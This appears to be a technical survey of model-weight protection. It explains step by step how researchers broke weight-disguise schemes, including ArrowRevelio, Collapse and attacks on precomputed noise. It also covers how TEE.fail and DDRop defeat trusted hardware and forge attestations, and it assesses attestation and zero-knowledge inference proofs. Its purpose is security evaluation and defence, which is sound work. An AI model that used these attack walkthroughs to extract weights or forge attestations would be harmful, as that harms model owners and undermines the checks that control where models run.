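Suppose each column in the example has a third number, and the mask affects only that number. The disguised columns might be (10, 20, 75) and (2, 6, 34), where the mask accounts for 70 of the 75 and 30 of the 34. If the base model's columns are (1.1, 2.9, 2.1) and (1.9, 4.1, 0.9), both disguised columns are closest in direction to the base model's first column, so ArrowMatch would fail. But a host that ignores the third number is left with the same numbers as in the original example and can match the columns as before.

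A real mask affects all the numbers in a column, so the host cannot simply delete a row. ArrowRevelio works in four steps:

1. **Find the mask.** Every column contains a different amount of *v*, so the columns differ from one another most along that direction. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds it.
2. **Remove that direction** from both the disguised columns and the base model's columns.
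3. **Pair the columns** one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity.
4. **Undo the disguise** by estimating the scale and the amount of mask in each column.

The attack needs one disguised copy of the weights and the base model. It does not need to ask the protected model any questions.

Liu and colleagues tested it on six fine-tuned models and put 99.92% to 100% of the columns back in the right order. The three rebuilt classifiers matched the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test questions, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. A rebuilt model that outlines growths in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. Two image generators were harder to copy exactly. In a set of emoji pictures, the rebuilt generator kept the main subject but changed accessories and backgrounds.

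An obvious response is to use more mask directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base, whose columns have 768 numbers in most layers, with a test that asks whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Mask directions | Columns put back in order | Same answer as the original | TEE's arithmetic compared with running the layers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
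| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Larger masks barely affect the matching, but they make the rebuilt model worse. The host cannot separate the secret weights from the mask along the mask's directions, so it has to use the base model's values there. In the three-number example, the host would recover the first two numbers well but could only copy the third from the base model. This hardly matters with one mask direction out of 768, but with 512 the host loses most of what fine-tuning added.

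With only two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than chance, so 512 directions do protect this model. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would if it ran the protected layers itself, without the GPU.

### Why the hardness argument failed

Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors, the problem of solving slightly wrong equations that underlies many FHE schemes. ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar:

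> base weights = disguised weights × secret matrix + small differences

The secret matrix undoes the disguise, and the small differences caused by fine-tuning correspond to the errors. Liu and colleagues found three faults in this argument.

Wang and colleagues' argument that ArrowCloak is hard to break runs in the wrong direction. They needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but they showed only that ArrowCloak can be written in the same form. An easy problem can have the same form as a hard one, as factoring 15 has the same form as factoring a 600-digit number.

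**The arithmetic does not work.** Learning with errors uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied each matrix by a large number and rounded the results. The two sides of the equation then no longer match, because one side is a product of two scaled matrices and is therefore scaled twice, while the other is scaled only once. For example, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but multiplying each number by 100 gives 50 × 40 = 2,000 on the left and 20 on the right.

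The standard problem is hard when the equations are random and the errors are independent of them. ArrowCloak doesn't meet these conditions, because its equations and errors both come from the same secret weights.

Wang and colleagues had checked that the differences were large enough and followed a bell curve, and Liu and colleagues repeated these checks. All 73 protected layers of BERT-Base passed, but the ArrowRevelio attack still put every column back in order. In an image classifier, the differences followed a bell curve in only one layer in 48.

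### Attacking every combination of disguises

Each of these attacks was aimed at a particular design, so an owner might hope that another mixture of the same disguises would survive. Zhou and colleagues, who had reduced seven published schemes to four basic disguises, tested this idea with an attack called Collapse in September 2026. They proved that every efficient combination of the four can be written as

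> disguised weights = (*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

Here *W* is the original matrix, *S* a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the shuffle. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one, and the same is true of scalings, so an owner who adds more of the same disguises gets weights that still fit this formula.

Collapse exploits a precaution in many schemes, which change their secrets regularly so that an attacker cannot study one disguise for long. Each change gives the host another disguised copy of the same weights to compare with the others.

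Suppose the low-rank mask in each copy has two directions. The host takes 32 columns from one copy and 32 from another. If both groups hide the same 32 original columns, 36 columns are enough to build all 64 (the 32 originals and two mask directions from each copy). The number needed rises by one for each column in the second group whose original is missing from the first. The host can calculate this number without knowing any secrets, so it swaps columns until the number falls to 36. It then removes one column from each group at a time to find which pairs hide the same original.

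Once it has matched four copies in this way, the host can work out the directions of the low-rank masks and subtract them. It then uses the base model for the first time, to find the original order of the columns, their approximate scale and the entries that the sparse mask changed. Finally, the host fine-tunes the result on a set of examples at most 1% of the size of the original training set.

Zhou and colleagues attacked five published schemes, including ArrowCloak and NNSplitter, and the combination of all four disguises. They tested four models with up to 1.54 billion weights. The rebuilt models averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the original weights. An attacker who fine-tuned the base model on the same examples, without using the disguised weights, reached only 62.5%. These accuracy figures come from single runs, but the gap between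 this last attacker and the rebuilt models is large and appears in every model and task.

Changing the secrets more often can therefore make the weights easier to steal. Keeping them fixed does not solve the problem either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one copy.

### Reusing noise prepared in advance

Some schemes disguise the data passing through the model as well as the weights. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE shuffles certain numbers before the GPU multiplies them. The host can see the numbers before and after the shuffle, so it could easily work out how they were reordered. To prevent this, the TEE first adds random noise to the numbers, then subtracts the noise's effect from the GPU's result.

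Calculating the effect of fresh noise takes a full multiplication by the weight matrix, which is the work the TEE was meant to avoid. A faster method is to prepare a few noise patterns and calculate their effects at the start, then mix the patterns in random amounts for each question. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that this shortcut exposes the whole model.

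Suppose the TEE has prepared only one noise pattern. The host sends it three zeros and gets back (5, 5, 10). Since the input was zero, the output is pure noise, so the host learns that the noise is always a multiple of (1, 1, 2). It then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 4, 6). Subtracting three times the pattern leaves (0, 1, 0), so the TEE has moved the first number to second place. No other position for the 1 would leave a multiple of the pattern. The host repeats this for each position to learn the whole shuffle.

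With ten patterns, the host needs about ten questions to learn the noise and then one more for each position. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about 6.2 minutes, in a simulation of the protocol. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1 took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

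Preparing more noise patterns only slows the attack, and mixing a random selection of them does not stop it. Fresh noise would stop it, but in one test it raised the wait for the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds. Saini and colleagues argue that a scheme like TransLinkGuard therefore has to reuse noise to run large language models at a practical speed. Their result applies to that faster version and requires a host that can feed the TEE numbers it chooses. ArrowRevelio and Collapse require only observation, except that Collapse also uses examples for fine-tuning.

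### Would a model trained from scratch be safer?

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both depend on a public model that resembles the secret one. Liu and colleagues tested this dependence by attacking a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 using a separately trained model of the same design. ArrowRevelio placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt model was right 51.83% of the time on the two-way film review test, which is close to guessing.

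An owner who fine-tunes a public model cannot rely on keeping secret which model they started from. Liu and colleagues scored each candidate base model on how clearly its columns matched the disguised ones. The right model scored 0.805 and the unrelated one 0.009. They compared only two candidates, but the difference was so large that a host could probably find the right base model in a much longer list.

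A model trained from scratch has no public base, so it should resist direct matching much better, but it is not necessarily safe. The early stages of Collapse compare disguised copies only with one another, so in principle they would also remove the low-rank mask from a model with no public relatives. The host would then have the original columns at unknown scales and in an unknown order, except for any entries a sparse mask had changed. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover the original weights from those columns. The reused-noise attack does not need a base model.

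The protection could also weaken over time. If an owner trains a model from scratch and later sells several fine-tuned versions, a leak of the original would give attackers a base model for all of them.

### Stronger disguises

Zhou and colleagues propose an extended scheme in which each disguised column combines two original columns. For example, the TEE could replace the columns of [[1, 2], [3, 4]] with their sum, (3, 7), and with twice the first plus three times the second, (8, 18). Neither new column points in the same direction as an original, so ArrowMatch cannot match either one to an original. The scheme mixes the rows in a similar way and disguises the input to compensate. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds to run with this scheme, compared with 923 with ArrowCloak.

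When Zhou and colleagues tried Collapse on the extended scheme, the rebuilt models had an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as models an attacker could make without the disguised weights. This average slightly understates the risk because it includes tests in which the disguised weights made the attacker's model worse, and a real attacker would ignore them in those cases. In other tests the weights still helped. On the film review test, for example, the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models reached 66.9% with the disguised weights and 51.2% without them.

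Zhou and colleagues also did not adapt Collapse to the new scheme, and they state that they "do not claim the universal security" of their design. An adapted attack might look for the pairs of columns that the TEE mixed. A layer with 768 columns has only about 295,000 possible pairs, which a computer could check quickly. The scheme also mixes the rows and adds masks, which prevents such a simple search but may not prevent a more careful one. Zhou and colleagues raise a related concern about GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes columns in groups. Because it chooses the groups based on how similar the columns are, a public base model may help an attacker guess them.

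Mao and colleagues offer an information-theoretic argument for the security of Amulet, which mixes all the rows and columns with random matrices. Such an argument would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and it can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The attacks on simpler masks also do not carry over directly to Amulet. But the proof does not fully cover language models because of the eigenvalue leak described earlier, and it does not settle whether a host could combine this leak with a public base model to recover more.

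### What happens to models in phone apps

Many developers use much weaker protection than any of these schemes. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone could copy them from the apps' files.

Encryption often failed too. Sun and colleagues ran the apps and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted models. They report in their abstract that this worked for 66% of the protected apps, but their detailed count is 347 apps, or 43%. Those 347 apps used only 18 different models, since many developers license the same model from a specialist company. A thief who extracts one popular model may therefore have the model that dozens of apps use.

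Later studies also found widespread exposure. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists the effectiveness of model theft as 48.81% in a 2024 study of 210,000 Android apps, or 33.83% for unique models. It also lists a reuse rate of 82.73% across 1,511 apps for DeMistify, a tool that automatically extracts models from apps and reuses them. The studies measured different things, so these figures do not show whether protection has improved since 2020.

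*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, explains that thieves often find unprotected models by looking for standard file endings. If a model is encrypted, they can intercept the code that loads it and copy the model from memory. Both approaches are much harder to automate when developers use their own encryption or unusual AI software. This may stop a casual thief who wants models from thousands of apps, but it offers less protection against someone after one valuable model.

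### What would settle the question

The disguises that researchers have broken so far do not even make theft cost more than the model is worth. ArrowRevelio took 11.5 seconds to rebuild BERT-Base on a single machine. Developing such an attack takes expertise, but Zhou and colleagues have published their code, which other attackers can build on.

The best evidence that a new scheme is secure would be a proof that anyone who rebuilds the model could also solve a problem cryptographers already consider hard. The proof would have to cover a host that has a public base model, collects many disguised copies and chooses what to send to the TEE. No scheme discussed here has such a proof for language models.

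Without a proof, confidence in a scheme has to come from serious attacks that failed. The extended scheme and Amulet need to be tested with attacks designed specifically for them, including attacks on large models trained from scratch. The lack of a published attack is weak evidence of security, because researchers propose defences more often than they test them. Of the papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about 22 proposed ways to protect models from theft and similar misuse, while only four presented attacks of that kind.

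## Does trusted hardware hold against the person who owns it?

Confidential computing keeps the weights inside protected hardware, so the host has no disguised copy to study. But the host may own that hardware.

In a cloud data centre, the attacker has usually broken into the software remotely and would have to get past guards to touch the server. A customer that runs a protected model on its own premises can open the server's case, attach equipment and keep trying for months. It can also buy a second server to practise on.

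### Learning secrets from encrypted memory

Server TEEs from Intel and AMD encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the encrypted data can still reveal secrets. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and its memory cannot decrypt it, but can see when a value repeats.

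Suppose a program uses a secret key made up of digits from 0 to 15. To save time, it first writes a table of 16 known values to memory, then looks up one entry for each digit of the key. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the program writes the table. If the ciphertext of entry 9 appears again, the next digit of the key is 9. After enough lookups, the attacker has the whole key without decrypting anything.

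The attacker records the traffic by placing a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A customer who owns the server already has that control.

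Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared shortly before TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that both worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not the signals on the wires.

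### What a stolen attestation key is worth

On Intel machines, the most valuable secret in memory is the key that every attestation report depends on. A single Intel program holds that key, and Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign any report they liked on any computer.

In the earlier example, a company's key server releases the decryption key for a diagnostic model only to an approved loader inside a TEE. A hospital with a stolen attestation key could get around this as follows:

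1. It writes its own program, which runs on an ordinary computer and creates a pair of keys.
2. It writes a report that contains the approved loader's hash and its own program's public key, and signs the report with the stolen key.
3. The key server finds a valid signature and the right hash, so it encrypts the decryption key for the hospital's program and sends it.
4. The hospital decrypts the weights and copies them.

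The model's owner may also demand an attestation from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues got past this check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. They could do this without breaking into a GPU because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's TEE to attest to the machine that the GPU is in.

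### Attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits another gap in the memory encryption, which keeps data secret but does not guarantee that it is the latest version, a property called freshness. If a program replaces "access allowed" with "access denied" in its memory, a device on the memory bus can block the write. The old entry then stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect the blocked write.

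The parts for the device cost $159, not counting labour and development. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do the rest through software. On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used blocked writes to gain access to memory that should have been out of reach, and then did two things with it:

- **They read another virtual machine's memory** by switching it into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so four attempts would work about 94% of the time. TDX's stronger integrity setting prevents this.
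- **They falsified an attestation** by running a virtual machine of their own and overwriting its recorded hash with that of a trusted program. The stronger setting does not prevent this.

The attacker gets the processor itself to sign the false attestation, without stealing a key, so revoking stolen keys would not stop it. The attack also contradicts Asad and Grunseid, who wrote in August 2026 that the hardware detects replay, in which an attacker feeds old data back to the processor.

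Another attack from September 2026 needs no physical access. AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each part of memory, and a security processor sets up this table when the server starts. *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the server's software can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to another device. The start-up checks then succeed even though the protections are not in place, and the hypervisor can read and change protected memory or forge attestations.

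In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) also looked for weaknesses in a confidential GPU, NVIDIA's H100, and reported all their findings to the company. In their slides, they conclude that the system secures bulk data but not always the information around it. For example, it encrypts the commands that the processor sends to the GPU but not the records that track the queue. This is far less serious than a leak of weights. Gu and colleagues also warn that much of NVIDIA's system is closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess, and that an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

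The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack on a GPU's memory that gave the attacker full control of the host computer. The RTX A6000 is a workstation card that predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, so the attack does not show that confidential mode fails.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

A GPU in confidential mode can block unauthorised access to its memory without encrypting the contents. Model weights can therefore be protected the whole time they are in GPU memory, as Asad and Grunseid write, and still be stored there as plain, readable numbers, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM*.

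The answer depends on the chip:

| Hardware | Data in GPU memory | Data passing between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Unencrypted, with access blocked | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 | Access blocked; NVIDIA mentions no encryption | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted on its way to and from the memory chips | Confidential mode launched for single GPUs only |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | "Protected", but NVIDIA does not specify encryption | Protected across the rack |

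The best evidence on the two Blackwell chips is a set of release notes from NVIDIA (2025), which state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory but don't state this for the B200. Together with the account by Jain and colleagues, this suggests that the B200 leaves its memory unencrypted. For the newest generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists memory among the things the system protects, which could mean either encryption or blocked access.

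The difference comes from where the memory is. The H100 and B200 have high-bandwidth memory inside the same package as the GPU, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections, with a high risk of destroying the chip. Jain and colleagues say this could recover the weights but do not demonstrate it. According to NVIDIA, the H100 also locks its memory during a reset until it has erased the contents, to prevent an attacker from restarting it to read leftover data.

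The links between Hopper GPUs are easier to reach. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise data on these links, and calls this a deliberate trade of security for speed. It adds that the attacker would need specialised equipment, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might cause errors that the user notices.

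An attacker who wants the weights has little reason to try any of this while the processor's memory is easier to attack. If the hospital can forge an attestation and obtain the decryption key, encrypting the GPU's memory doesn't protect the weights.

### Three places where the hardware might be

Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks they design their products to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for this reason, the company plans no mitigations.

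*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) claims more, excluding only "sophisticated" physical attacks. It aims to protect against "basic" ones, such as interposers on DDR memory. But NVIDIA leaves the encryption of that memory to the Intel or AMD processor, and TEE.fail used such an interposer two months after NVIDIA updated the white paper. A model's owner should therefore assume that the whole system resists physical attack only as well as its processor does.

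**In a guarded data centre**, the makers' reply is reasonable. An outsider would have to get an interposer past guards and identity checks, install it in the right server and leave unnoticed. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company that builds on TEEs, quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer. She argues that a large cloud company would not order staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy its business.

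But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician could still install the device, a supplier could add it during shipping, or a government could compel access. Guards also don't protect against attacks like Mior, which an intruder can carry out through software.

**On a customer's premises**, the model owner's main worry is an attack by someone with physical access, which the makers acknowledge they did not design their products to stop. Companies such as Dell and SpaceXAI still rely on confidential GPUs there. The equipment for such an attack costs very little compared with the value of a leading model, so the model owner has to rely on the difficulty of the attack and the customer's reluctance to break a contract. That may be enough with a hospital, which has a reputation to protect and little use for stolen weights. It is much weaker protection against a rival developer or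 a foreign government.

**In an anonymous network**, the hardware makers' reply is of almost no use to a model's owner. Some blockchain projects let anyone contribute a server that presents a valid attestation, with no contract and no check on who owns the server. In the WireTap work, researchers used a forged attestation to join one such project's test network and received the secret that its members share. They recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary members. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had further entry controls or added them.

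A larger network also makes a leak more likely, because every host that receives the weights gives someone another chance to steal them. If each of 100 hosts had an independent 1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be 63%.

### Flaws that need new chips

Firmware updates can fix some of these flaws. An attestation includes the firmware version, so once the maker has released a fix, the model's owner can set the key server to refuse machines that have not installed it. Mior exploits the way the machine sets itself up, a kind of flaw that makers can often correct in firmware.

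TEE.fail is different because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update these circuits on existing processors. A vulnerable server therefore stays vulnerable, yet still passes attestation as fully up to date. DDRop also exploits a gap in the memory encryption, which doesn't check freshness. Firmware might block particular uses of the attack, but a full repair would need hardware that performs this check.

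### Better encryption, proof of location and tamper detection

Encryption with freshness checks would address both TEE.fail and DDRop. NVIDIA already uses it on the link between processor and GPU. The sender encrypts each message with a new number, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. Both ends keep count, so if an attacker resends an old message, its number doesn't match the receiver's count and the receiver rejects it.

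This is harder for memory, because a program can read and write any part of it in any order. The processor needs a separate count for every small block and must also protect the counts. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. Intel's older SGX had stronger protection, but Chuang and colleagues explain that it covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that protection to support a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining the stronger protection with that much memory needs more research.

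Another remedy is to verify where the machine is. An ordinary attestation identifies the hardware and software but not the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get an Intel attestation that looks like one from Google's data centre. Several measures could prevent this:

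- **Approved processors:** the key server accepts only individual processors that it knows to be in secure places.
- **Signed ownership:** the company that runs the data centre signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Microsoft's cloud has a version of this, and Intel has published a general standard, although its tools were not ready when the essay appeared.
- **Witnesses:** in a scheme called Proof of Cloud, people check in person which provider controls a machine. This is difficult to do for large numbers of processors.

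A proof of location also has to apply to the machine that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common way of combining attestation with encrypted connections. An attacker could divert a user's connection to a compromised server while the user verifies a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

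Even a perfect proof of location would not protect a model on a customer's premises, because it would confirm that the server is in the hospital, where the hospital's staff can open it. Location checks help mainly by keeping the model in data centres that the model's owner trusts, so they do not suit customers who want it on their own site.

Tamper detection fits this case better. The model's owner could put the server in a sealed case with sensors that erase the keys when someone opens it, as banks do with the devices that hold their most important keys. Sealing a whole AI server would make repairs and cooling harder, and the model's owner would have to trust that the customer could not disable the sensors. Software checks are a poor substitute. They could look for the slower memory speeds that earlier DDR5 interposers required, but DDRop runs at full speed. Some researchers are working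 on chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations that probing tends to destroy, but these chips are years away.

Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the GPU's memory, a cheaper measure that makes a raw copy hard to piece together. They aim only to make an attack harder, and their method does not protect against someone who controls the software that runs the model.

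### What an owner can rely on

Cohere's *Security Model* is unusually open about the limits of this technology. Cohere, which develops language models, offers a hosted service that uses TEEs to keep customers' questions and answers private. It lists four risks that remain:

- **Side channels:** an attacker may infer secrets from timing or other traces of the hardware's activity.
- **Deep physical access:** an attacker may measure a chip's power use or probe inside it.
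- **Metadata:** outsiders can see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer uses.
- **Availability:** whoever operates the machines can stop the service.

The list is useful, but its examples of physical attack, power measurements and chip probing, understate the danger, because an attacker can use a cheap device on the memory bus instead. Cohere also says the design protects against a privileged insider at the cloud provider. It does if the insider works through software the makers have kept secure, but it may not if the insider has physical access to the servers.

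Trusted hardware protects a model well against a stolen disk or an intruder in the host's ordinary software, provided that the key server rejects machines with known flaws. In a well-guarded data centre run by a company with no interest in the weights, it also makes theft by an insider difficult and risky. On a customer's premises, it stops casual copying, and a customer who defeats it cannot plausibly claim to have copied the model by accident. A skilled and determined customer may still succeed. Until processors have stronger memory encryption and servers can detect tampering, model owners should install on customers' machines only models whose theft they could tolerate.

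## Can outsiders inspect a protected model?

Customers, regulators and safety researchers may all want to inspect a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a single property, transparency, but an outsider may want any of four things:

- **to read the weights**, in order to study or adapt the model;
- **to know the architecture**;
- **to know that the promised model is the one running**, and not a cheaper substitute;
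- **to know that the model hides no unwanted behaviour**, such as a harmful answer that appears only after a secret phrase.

A researcher with access to all of a model's weights may still miss a hidden trigger. A customer may also have proof of which model is answering without knowing anything about how it behaves.

### Reading the weights and the architecture

Fingerprinting is the only one of the four families that leaves the weights readable. The public gets the weights with the fingerprints already trained in, and the owner keeps the earlier version. Read strictly, the definition by Cheng and colleagues requires the original weights, so fingerprinted models fail it too, although Cheng and colleagues mark them "yes" in their table. For most research, the difference between the two versions is small, because a well-made set of fingerprints hardly changes the model's abilities.

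The other three families hide the weights but not always the architecture. Fully homomorphic encryption leaves the architecture public, while functional encryption could in principle hide it. In partitioned inference, the graphics processor handles every disguised matrix, so the host can count the layers and measure their sizes. Software obfuscation can add false layers. A trusted execution environment can hide the architecture completely, though the size of the encrypted file still reveals roughly how many weights the model has.

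From a model's architecture, an outsider can work out how large the model is and how much computing each answer needs, but can infer very little about its behaviour. Every fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B has the same architecture, whether its developer trained it to help doctors or to write spam. Owners may still want to keep the architecture secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the number of layers, their width and the number format among the details that a proof for a closed model should not reveal.

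### Checking which model is running

Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a company selling access to a large model could save money by secretly answering with a smaller one. It could also round the weights more coarsely than advertised or drop part of a long document. Customers would struggle to notice any of this from the model's answers alone.

A host that runs the model can hash the file, even if it is obfuscated or encrypted, and compare the result with a hash the owner has published. This does not work if the owner puts a different fingerprint in each host's copy, because the copies then have different hashes and a host cannot tell whether the fingerprints are the only difference.

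Users who reach the model over a network need evidence from the machine of which program it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides this through attestation, which includes a hash of the program, but the hash is useful only if someone the users trust has examined that program.

### Attesting how a model was made and tested

In January 2026, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, described a system that attests to a model's properties as well as its identity. A regulator could use it to learn a secret model's score on a safety test:

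1. The regulator asks for the test and sends a random number, so that the host cannot reuse an old report.
2. A program inside a TEE loads the model and the test questions and calculates their hashes.
3. The program runs the test on a confidential GPU and hashes the score.
4. The processor signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and evidence that the GPU is genuine.
5. The regulator compares the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts, such as the publisher of the test.

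A later report can show that the model with the same hash answered a user's question. Chantasantitam and colleagues define similar reports for data preparation, training and fine-tuning, so an owner can link the reports into a history of the model.

Training data is often too large for the TEE's memory, so the program reads it from a disk that the host controls, taking records in random order. Because an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change with the order, the program hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together. If three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the host cannot swap two records unnoticed.

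Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. They report an overhead of 46% to 66% for a single question, but they calculate it as a share of the longer time. Compared with the same TEE without these reports, a single question took two to three times as long:

| Model | One question | Chat with 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 → 43.3 seconds | 227 → 256 seconds |
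| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 → 40.6 seconds | 471 → 490 seconds |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 → 29.9 seconds | 233 → 249 seconds |

The program spends nearly all the extra time hashing the model, which it does once per session, so the delay matters much less in a long chat. Fine-tuning took at most about 2% longer.

The design does not defend against physical attacks, including devices on the memory bus. A host that used such an attack to steal an attestation key could report any score. Even a truthfully reported score measures only how the model did on that test.

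### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The commitment is a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.

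Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose a provider claims that

> [[1, 1], [2, 0]] × [[1, 2], [3, 4]] = [[4, 6], [2, 4]]

After the provider has committed to its claim, the checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10. Multiplying the columns of the claimed result by 1 and 10 and adding them gives (64, 42). Doing the same to the second matrix gives (21, 43), and multiplying the first matrix by that also gives (64, 42), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 5 in place of 4, the claimed result would have given (65, 42) and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this test needs about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the calculation.

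Proofs for language models use more complex versions of this test. The checker never sees the weights. The provider answers random challenges about them, shows that the answers match the commitment, and uses random masks to hide everything else.

Until recently, this was extremely slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds for each token of Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a complete run of zkLLM, a faster system from 2024, on the same model. Two much faster systems, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Solberg (*Sable*, 2026) tested Sable on a single GPU.

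| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One complete run | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One run | About 22 seconds, without a GPU | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights) | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
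| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random checks on one answer | 450 seconds | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete |

FlashProve's figure is easy to misread because, according to Solberg, each proof by default checks only the one token after the window. A GPU therefore checks about one token of an answer every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser rule. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

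Sable checks a whole answer. This costs 41 to 50 times as much as producing the answer, or about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But each proof leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, and FlashProve is more relevant to owners who want to keep their weights secret.

Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI software gives slightly different results depending on the order of its additions. FlashProve's version picks a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version does so at 13.7% of positions. A provider that wants its proofs to match its answers must serve the whole-number version.

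Song avoids this by leaving the ordinary model unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of the calculation afterwards, with an allowance for rounding. However, the default thresholds would let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

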